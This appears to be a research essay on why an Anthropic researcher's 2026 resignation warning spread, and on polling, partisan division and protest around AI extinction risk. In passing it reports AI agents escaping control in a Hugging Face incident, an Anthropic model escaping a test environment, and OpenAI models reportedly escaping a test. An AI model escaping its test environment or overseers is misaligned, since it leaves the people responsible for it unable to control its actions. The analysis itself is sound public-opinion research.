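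### Six warnings from insiders

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Later that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Hinton's departure and several later warnings with Coxon's:

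| Date | Warning | Reported views on X |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | No comparable figure |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | No comparable figure |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | Letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies | No comparable figure |
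| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | More than 100 million within days |

In the July letter, Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and others asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

View counts depend heavily on when someone reads them. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives Sharma's letter more than 7 million views. Coxon's post had over 115 million on 9 September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), over 150 million the next afternoon, according to Forlini (2026), and 169 million by 13 September, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). After about two days, Coxon's post led Sharma's letter by roughly 150 to 1, but the higher counts for each put the ratio at about 24 to 1. About two thirds of the views of Coxon's post came within roughly the first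 day, so attention was already slowing by the end of the week.

X's view count can also include the same person several times, and it includes people who scroll past. Fortune (2026) nonetheless reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million "people" overnight. Suppose, for illustration, that each person saw the post four times on average and that half of them were American. Then 169 million views would mean about 21 million Americans, or roughly 8% of the country's adults. That would still be a huge audience for a researcher few people had heard of, and it leaves out everyone who learned of the resignation from television or a newspaper. But view counts don't measure whether people read the post, believed it or remembered it a month later.

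The counts also don't show that insiders always reach more people than protesters. The Van Gogh soup video got about eight times as many views as Leike's resignation. Both cases are unusual, as is Coxon's, because most warnings and most protests get far less attention. A fair comparison would compare the average warning with the average protest, and nobody has done that.

### Why Coxon's warning spread

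Colleagues backed Coxon almost at once, and their responses gave journalists a new story every day or two. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as replying "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Another safety researcher there, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published an essay calling on the leading companies to slow down together.

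Coxon also gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving two months before they would have vested, he told Axios. He therefore no longer gained from making the company seem powerful, which matters because some people suspect that talk of extinction is a sales pitch.

Hostility to data centres, which hardly existed when Hinton left Google, may have made the public more receptive to warnings about AI risk. Lichtenberg reports that three organizations tracking public opinion found it turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In polls by Gallup and by YouGov for *The Economist*, at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the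 year. People who already blame AI companies for their electricity bills may more readily believe that these companies are reckless in other ways.

The Hugging Face incident could also have drawn attention to AI risk by giving people a real example of AI agents escaping control. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* lists other trouble that year, including an Anthropic model that escaped a test environment in April and a government order in June that took two of the company's models offline.

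The July letter is a problem for all of these explanations. It had far more endorsements than Coxon, many from more senior people. It came out after the public had turned against data centres and, by Lichtenberg's account, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test (apparently the Hugging Face incident). Yet Lichtenberg says no warning before Coxon's post produced such an immediate response from both American parties. Within about two days of the post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

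One difference is the wording. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but in the line quoted from it, Leike complains that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote that the world was "in peril" from several crises at once, and the July letter was a request for policy tools. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which a reader can understand without any background. Still, Hinton and the 2023 statement were also fairly blunt. Coxon's warning may have needed all of the blunt wording, the sacrifice, the endorsements and the angry public to spread so far, and luck may also have helped. Because no other warning has spread as far, we can't tell which of these were necessary.

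### How an availability cascade works

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how luck could matter so much. In an availability cascade, a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. The name comes from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

A cascade has two parts, and the first concerns what people believe. In one example, Ames appears to believe that an abandoned waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but accepts the claim because Ames does. Cotton would have called it silly, but starts to take it seriously because Ames and Barr both believe it. Douglas sees three alarmed people and agrees without further thought, and Entin decides that so many friends can't be wrong. All five now believe the dump is dangerous, though perhaps only Ames has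 looked at any evidence.

The second part is about what people are willing to say. Some people doubt the claim but repeat it or keep quiet to avoid seeming callous or stupid. Listeners mistake this for sincere agreement, which persuades them. As doubters fall silent, the remaining ones hear less doubt from others and begin to wonder what they have missed. News coverage grows along with the talk, making the danger even easier to bring to mind.

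For this to happen, most people must know little about the subject themselves, and some must be easier to persuade than others. A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much can then depend on one person. In a group of 100 people, each might speak up only once enough others have. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first sets off the second, those two set off the third, and eventually all 100 speak. If only the second person changed, and needed two others instead of one, the first would speak and nobody would follow.

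The two groups are almost the same, but many people join in with the first person to speak out in one group, and nobody does in the other. If Hubinger had been offline on the evening of 8 September, or X's software had shown the post to different people first, Coxon's warning might have drawn no more attention than Sharma's.

Coxon's description of the industry suggests that social pressure had previously discouraged warnings like his. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Kuran and Sunstein discuss a similar possibility with global warming. If people who stress its seriousness are treated as fanatics, others who agree may hide their views, which delays action on a real problem. An insider who speaks first can make it safer for colleagues to follow. Critics of AI protest fear professional harm,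 but a scientist probably risks less of it by agreeing with a former colleague than with a protester chained to a door.

If the response was a cascade, the number of people repeating the warning is poor evidence that it was true, though it may still have been true. Kuran and Sunstein write that opinions formed this way can be fragile, because most people who hold them have little information of their own. Some of September's alarm could therefore fade if equally prominent insiders said something reassuring.

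### What changed in the polls

Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. About half thought AI leaders who warned of this were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presents the results alongside Coxon's post and Amodei's essay. But neither article gives an earlier result for the same question, so the poll can't show that the post or the essay changed anyone's mind.

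Comparing Politico's poll with one from before the summer doesn't reliably show whether concern rose, because the questions and samples differed. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found in late May and early June that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In Politico's poll, which wasn't limited to registered voters, 37% called the risk "significant" or "almost certain", but a significant risk can be well short of likely.

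Repeated questions are more useful. The first two in the table come from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the third from Pew Research Center (2026), the next two from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, and the last from Gallup.

| What Americans said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
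| The people leading AI development don't represent my interests | 37%, April 2025 | 47%, March 2026 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64%, 2024 | 71%, June 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (liberals) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (conservatives) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |
| Technology is the country's most important problem | 1% or less, November 2025 to August 2026 | 1%, September 2026 |

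The first three changes came before Coxon resigned, so Americans were already growing more suspicious of AI. Concern about AI ending the human race had also risen in YouGov's polls during 2025. The increase among liberals spans three years, and some or all of it could have come before September.

Few repeated poll questions cover a shorter period. Quinnipiac's question about whether AI would do more harm than good got almost the same answers in September as in March, despite the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's post. Answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question didn't change either, although some of September's respondents may have answered before the post. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, suggests by its title that concern was growing. But if concern was already rising, it would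 probably have been higher in September than in the spring even without Coxon's departure from his job.

There is good evidence that the resignation got the attention of politicians and journalists, but little evidence so far that it made AI risk a higher priority for the public.

### Did protest prepare the ground?

Activists could reply that Coxon's warning spread because people like them had been repeating it since 2023. This is consistent with the order of events, since the hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind came a year before the resignation, and hundreds of people marched to the companies' San Francisco offices that July.

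But the protests were small, and other campaigns had much better-documented audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes AI safety groups paying or training online creators to cover the subject. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had a total of just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million. The trailer for a documentary on the danger of AI had 5.8 million. If anyone in the AI safety movement prepared the public for Coxon, these creators seem more likely to have done so than the protesters.

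Lichtenberg attributes the response to Coxon mostly to anger about data centres and doesn't mention any AI safety protests. But much of that anger was expressed through protest, with residents fighting local projects and marching on Virginia's state capital. Protest may well have contributed to the response, then, although the protesters were mostly worried about their bills and water, and probably few were trying to draw attention to extinction risk.

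Protest might also have worked by influencing the insiders. Anthropic's employees could see Reichstadter's hunger strike, and according to Trazzi, the one at DeepMind won some support from staff. An employee who walked past a hunger striker every morning might find it harder to stay at the company or to keep quiet. A researcher could investigate this simply by asking Coxon and the people who signed the July letter what influenced them, though they might not know or might prefer not to credit a protest.

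The evidence that protest matters afterward is a little better. PauseAI's November rally was far larger than its earlier protests, as we would expect if attention leads people to protest. Kirby found the same pattern for environmental issues in Britain. Birkland notes that an event helps advocates argue more effectively, and the November protesters could point to an insider who agreed with them. Forlini complained that Coxon's resignation had left people frightened without telling them what to do about it, whereas a protest for a ban on self-improving AI at least offers a course of action.

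### Separating protest, events and insiders

The causes are hard to separate mainly because they came so close together. Coxon's post, Hubinger's reply, Amodei's essay and Politico's poll all fell within eight days. An incident can also lead insiders to speak out, their warnings can bring people to a protest, and the protest can prompt more insiders to speak. Crediting whatever came first would attribute all the attention to the incident, even if people would have forgotten it without the warnings and protest.

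Suitable opinion data are also scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that few surveys have asked the same questions about AI over many years and most give only a snapshot. A year-round survey on AI could follow the German one that Brehm and Gruhl used, but add an open question about the country's problems. Researchers could then compare responses from the weeks around dozens of protests, incidents and resignations. Protests planned months ahead would be the most informative, as they were for Gethin and Pons.

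Following the same people over time would help even more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 American adults about AI in both the early spring and the summer of 2026, keeping 93% of its earlier sample. If it interviewed them again, it could ask which protests, incidents and warnings they had heard of, and see whose views had changed. But people who follow the news closely would have heard of all three, so the panel couldn't completely separate their effects.

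An experiment could test directly whether protest prepares people for a warning. Researchers would randomly assign participants to read about a protest, about Coxon's resignation, about the protest and then a week later the resignation, or about neither. Suppose that afterward the share naming AI as a top problem was as follows (the figures are invented):

| | No resignation article | Resignation article |
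|---|---|---|
| **No protest article** | 20% | 28% |
| **Protest article** | 22% | 35% |

The resignation adds 8 points on its own and 13 points among people who had read about the protest. The 5-point difference is the part explained by the protest preparing people for the warning. If it were zero, the protest would have raised attention a little without making the warning more effective, and if it were negative, the protest would have made people less willing to listen. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 2,400 people in each of the four groups. Many of them would already have heard of Coxon, so researchers would do better to run the experiment with the next insider's warning, in the first hours before most people know about it.

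## Does attention to AI risk divide the public by party?

By September 2026, conservatives were less worried about AI than liberals, although Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both voiced alarm about it that month. In YouGov's polls on whether AI could end humanity, conservatives went from 3 points more concerned than liberals in 2023 to 17 points less concerned in September 2026.

Nearly all the change came from liberals, whose concern rose from 42% to 61%. Conservatives' answers hardly changed. If YouGov interviewed about 300 people in each group, as is typical in a poll of 1,000, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 8 points. The 2023 gap could then easily have been due to chance, but the 2026 gap is too large for that.

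In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought the wording of YouGov's 2023 question probably biased the results. But wording that exaggerates concern should affect both groups, so it can't easily explain why only liberals changed.

Later polls that month also found a gap between the parties. Between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. These figures leave out people who saw a milder risk. A week later, Labow reports, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

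### What the parties disagree about

Democrats and Republicans could disagree about whether the danger from AI is real, what the government should do about it, or whether to believe the people warning of it. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, helps to separate these disagreements.

| What people said in September 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
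|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Their priority for AI is safety, not innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| They approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |

The parties disagree most about Trump and least about safety. They also largely agree on the government's goals. Labow found that similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

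The disagreement over policy is therefore mostly about what people would give up for safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's September poll, in which respondents were split on whether the United States should slow down if it might fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to put staying ahead first.

Support for AI rules can be high even among people who doubt the danger. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found support for six policies both among people who worried about catastrophe and among those who didn't. The proposals it lists include a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips.

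Some rules are so popular that both parties must support them, such as the independent safety standards that 86% of adults backed in Quinnipiac's September poll. Suppose Republicans make up 30% of adults. Even if every one of the other 14% were a Republican, Republican support would still be

(30 − 14) / 30 ≈ 53%

Republicans and Democrats also agree that states should be free to regulate AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) describes three 2025 surveys that found overwhelming opposition in both parties to a federal law overriding state AI laws. But the parties differ somewhat even on popular rules. Penta Group's *Both parties agree on AI just not why*, a consultancy's collection of other pollsters' results, reports a 12-point gap between them on requiring a safety review before companies release new models.

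Engagious also found that it matters who gives the warning. It tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. This is a problem for AI safety campaigners, who often quote these men to show that the fear is respectable. The experiment with fictional nanotechnology experts suggests that conservatives might respond better to someone who shares their values.

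None of these polls asked about protesters, so we don't know whether Republicans dislike them more than Democrats do.

### How politicians' positions reach their voters

Few people have time to study AI, so many rely on elite cues, which are signals from politicians, experts or other prominent figures about what to think. These cues can make an issue partisan. Politicians in one party take a position, and their opponents take the other side. Journalists report the argument with party labels attached. Voters then adopt their own party's view, or reject an idea because the other party likes it.

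James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested how party polarization affects people's opinions on a policy in a 2013 experiment. According to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), they gave people strong or weak arguments for and against the policy, told some of them where the parties stood, and varied whether the parties seemed polarized. When the parties seemed polarized, people followed their own party more, paid less attention to the quality of the arguments and felt more confident in their opinions.

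A made-up example shows why more attention to an issue doesn't always divide people. Suppose hearing their leaders makes Democrats 10 points more concerned about AI and Republicans 10 points less. If *h* is the share of each party that has heard them, the gap is

10*h* − (−10*h*) = 20*h*

The gap between the parties is 2 points when 10% of people have heard about AI risk and 16 points when 80% have. But if leaders of both parties gave the same warning and all their voters reacted the same way, no gap would open, no matter how many people heard it.

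In September 2026 the parties' leaders differed in what they said about AI, but they weren't neatly opposed. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to expand AI as fast as possible and attacked "doomers" online, while other Republicans were more nuanced. Democrats stressed the urgency of the issue but had no shared plan.

Republican voters had not simply adopted Trump's position on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% weren't sure. Most put safety first, although more of them thought Trump prioritized innovation (42%) than safety (28%). The poll was taken the same week he attacked "doomers", so the effect of that attack may not have shown up yet.

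Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. Republicans led Democrats by 42% to 40% in the New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild covers. In Labow's poll, where people could choose neither party, 39% did, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more.

According to earlier research summarized by Allaham and colleagues, an issue becomes politicized only when people hold opposing positions on it, the news covers it heavily, and the public considers it relevant. By September 2026, AI risk had plenty of coverage, and most Americans said it concerned them. It was still unclear how firmly the parties would take opposite sides.

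The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation gave evidence both for and against a partisan divide. On the right, both Cruz and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, expressed alarm. A week after Coxon's post, AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026) reported that Sanders and Bannon had spoken at the same AI conference. Both thought Washington was moving too slowly, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026).

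In Congress, however, most of the dozens of members who called for urgent action were Democrats. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) names Anna Paulina Luna, who wanted a special session on AI, among the few Republicans. House Republican leaders showed no sign that week of treating AI risk as urgent, and many Democrats talked about dealing with it in 2027 if they won a majority in the November elections.

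Politicians who share a fear may also want different remedies. Sanders was preparing a bill with the Democrat Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. The Republican Nathaniel Moran had proposed a compulsory "kill switch" with the Democrat Ted Lieu, but wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Not every Democrat was alarmed. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, much as critics of AI protest have warned.

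These exceptions show that AI risk had not become a settled party issue. They are weaker evidence about voters, who may hear far more from Trump than from Luna or Moran.

### What divided lawmakers over early AI bills

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Of the legislators surveyed, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

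The researchers identify four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can set the parties against each other:

| Trigger | Helped the parties agree | Drove them apart |
|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | Secrecy, privacy | Racial bias |
| What the law would require | Telling people that a company uses AI | Reporting data on race |
| Who takes part | Academics, businesses threatened by AI | Civil rights groups against insurers |
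| Which policy area the bill falls under | Government use of AI | Insurance and consumer protection |

Idaho's law concerned software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and opponents disputed this. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software reached its results. Lawmakers removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. The bail industry had helped write the bill because the software threatened its business.

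In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats may have seen a weak rule as a first step and Republicans may have hoped no further rules would follow.

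Colorado's law on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote in 2021. Civil rights and consumer groups had argued with the insurance industry over it, and no academics had testified. A bill on facial recognition won more Republican support the following year. Six academics backed it, and the police and other users of the technology were divided.

This research covers lawmakers rather than the public. Only about 2% of the legislators invited to the survey took part, and the case studies include only bills that became law, none of which was about human extinction.

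Still, the findings suggest why extinction risk could appeal to both parties at first. It is a new problem that neither party has claimed, and scientists are prominent among those raising it. The measures protesters want are harder to agree on, because a ban on self-improving AI would restrict companies much more than a rule about telling job applicants when AI is used. Who takes part also matters, since a Republican who learns about AI protest from the occupation organized by the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, might reasonably conclude that it is a left-wing cause.

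Jacobson and colleagues think agreement became harder as companies coordinated their lobbying and people connected AI with older party disputes. In state votes, Democrats and liberal lawmakers are already more likely to support consumer protections on AI, according to *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* finds that Democratic-led states are among those that introduce the most AI bills.

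### Could protest have opened the gap?

The climate research gives some reason to suspect that protest contributes to a partisan divide. Social Change Lab's surveys around the M25 blockade and the Grand National both suggested that a protest can win over people who already sympathize while putting off those who don't. If liberals were already more sympathetic to people who protest against large companies, the same action could please them and annoy conservatives.

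Allaham and colleagues found that some news sources describe AI risks in politicized language, so people's reactions might also depend on which sources they read. But in the trial of 100 British articles, the way journalists wrote about disruption made little detectable difference.

YouGov's trend also doesn't look like a typical backlash, because conservatives' concern about extinction risk stayed at about 45%. We would expect it to fall if protest had put them off the idea. A backlash could still have been masked if, for example, frightening news raised their concern by 10 points while their dislike of protesters lowered it by 11.

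Another possibility is that protests persuaded liberals, but it is hard to see how they could account for most of the 19-point rise. If a quarter of American adults are liberals, that is roughly 12 million people. When YouGov took its September poll, no American protest about AI safety had drawn more than hundreds of people, and much of the coverage was local or on technology sites.

### Other explanations

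Opposition to the president explains more of the pattern. People tend to trust a powerful new technology less when the other party is in charge of it. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (prorevnews, 2026) quotes Pew Research Center as saying that Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, when Joe Biden took office. By June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, the difference had disappeared. Democrats' near-unanimous disapproval of Trump in *Trump and AI* also fits this explanation, although people who dislike a president tend to disapprove of nearly everything he does.

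Many Democrats may also distrust AI companies because their executives seem close to the Trump administration. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But Engagious found that liberals were the ones persuaded by Musk's and Altman's warnings, which is odd if liberals fear AI because they distrust these men. Perhaps people who distrust a company still believe its executives when they admit its product is dangerous. The companies' relations with the government also weren't uniformly friendly. In June, officials forced two of Anthropic's models offline.

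Anger about data centres is less likely to have created the gap, because both parties share it. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All*, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents oppose building data centres locally. Penta Group found an 11-point gap between the parties on where to build them. Worry about their environmental effects could have affected Democrats more, but that would not by itself make anyone fear extinction.

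Rival lobbying could affect public opinion mainly through politicians. If companies persuade Republican leaders to oppose regulation while safety groups work mostly with Democrats, voters will hear opposing messages from the two parties. Leading the Future's $75 million is enough to reach voters directly, but nobody seems to have measured how its spending has affected public opinion.

How often people use AI doesn't help explain the gap. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026), 28% of very conservative people said they used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal people. An earlier YouGov poll found that frequent users were more worried about extinction than people who never used AI, so we would expect conservatives' higher use to make them more worried.

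Fear of extinction doesn't obviously follow from liberal values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed arguments by guests on a technology podcast and found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Podcast guests aren't typical voters, but the finding makes it more plausible that the public's split comes from party loyalties than from the argument itself.

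Comparing countries could help separate these explanations. Britain has had AI protests but not Trump. If concern about extinction rose equally among Labour and Conservative voters as London's protests grew, American party politics would explain the partisan divide in the United States better than protest does.

### Did the gap open before protests grew?

The surveys give only a rough date. YouGov's two extinction polls compare liberals with conservatives, and the others compare Democrats with Republicans.

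| Date | Concern | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI could end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| About March 2026 | A technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| September 2026 | AI could end humanity | 61% | 44% |

The third row comes from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. Clearer Thinking, a site that publishes psychological research, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its data are from October 2025, a month after the first hunger strikes began.

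Taken at face value, these results suggest that the gap opened after October 2025 and was visible by about March 2026. Small protests had taken place since 2023 without producing any clear division. The gap would have appeared before hundreds of people marched in San Francisco in July 2026, and months before PauseAI's rally of about 1,000 people on 21 November.

But the questions differed. The March poll question covered any technology, so Democrats may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Pew and Clearer Thinking measured general concern about AI, so a party gap over extinction could have opened earlier without appearing in their results. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2025 study that had already found growing party differences over how to govern AI.

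YouGov also asked about extinction in its 2025 polling, and breaking down those answers by ideology would show much more precisely when the gap appeared. If liberals' concern began rising soon after Trump took office in January 2025, opposition to the president would be the most likely cause. If most of the rise came in September 2026, Coxon's warning and the political argument that followed would be more likely causes.
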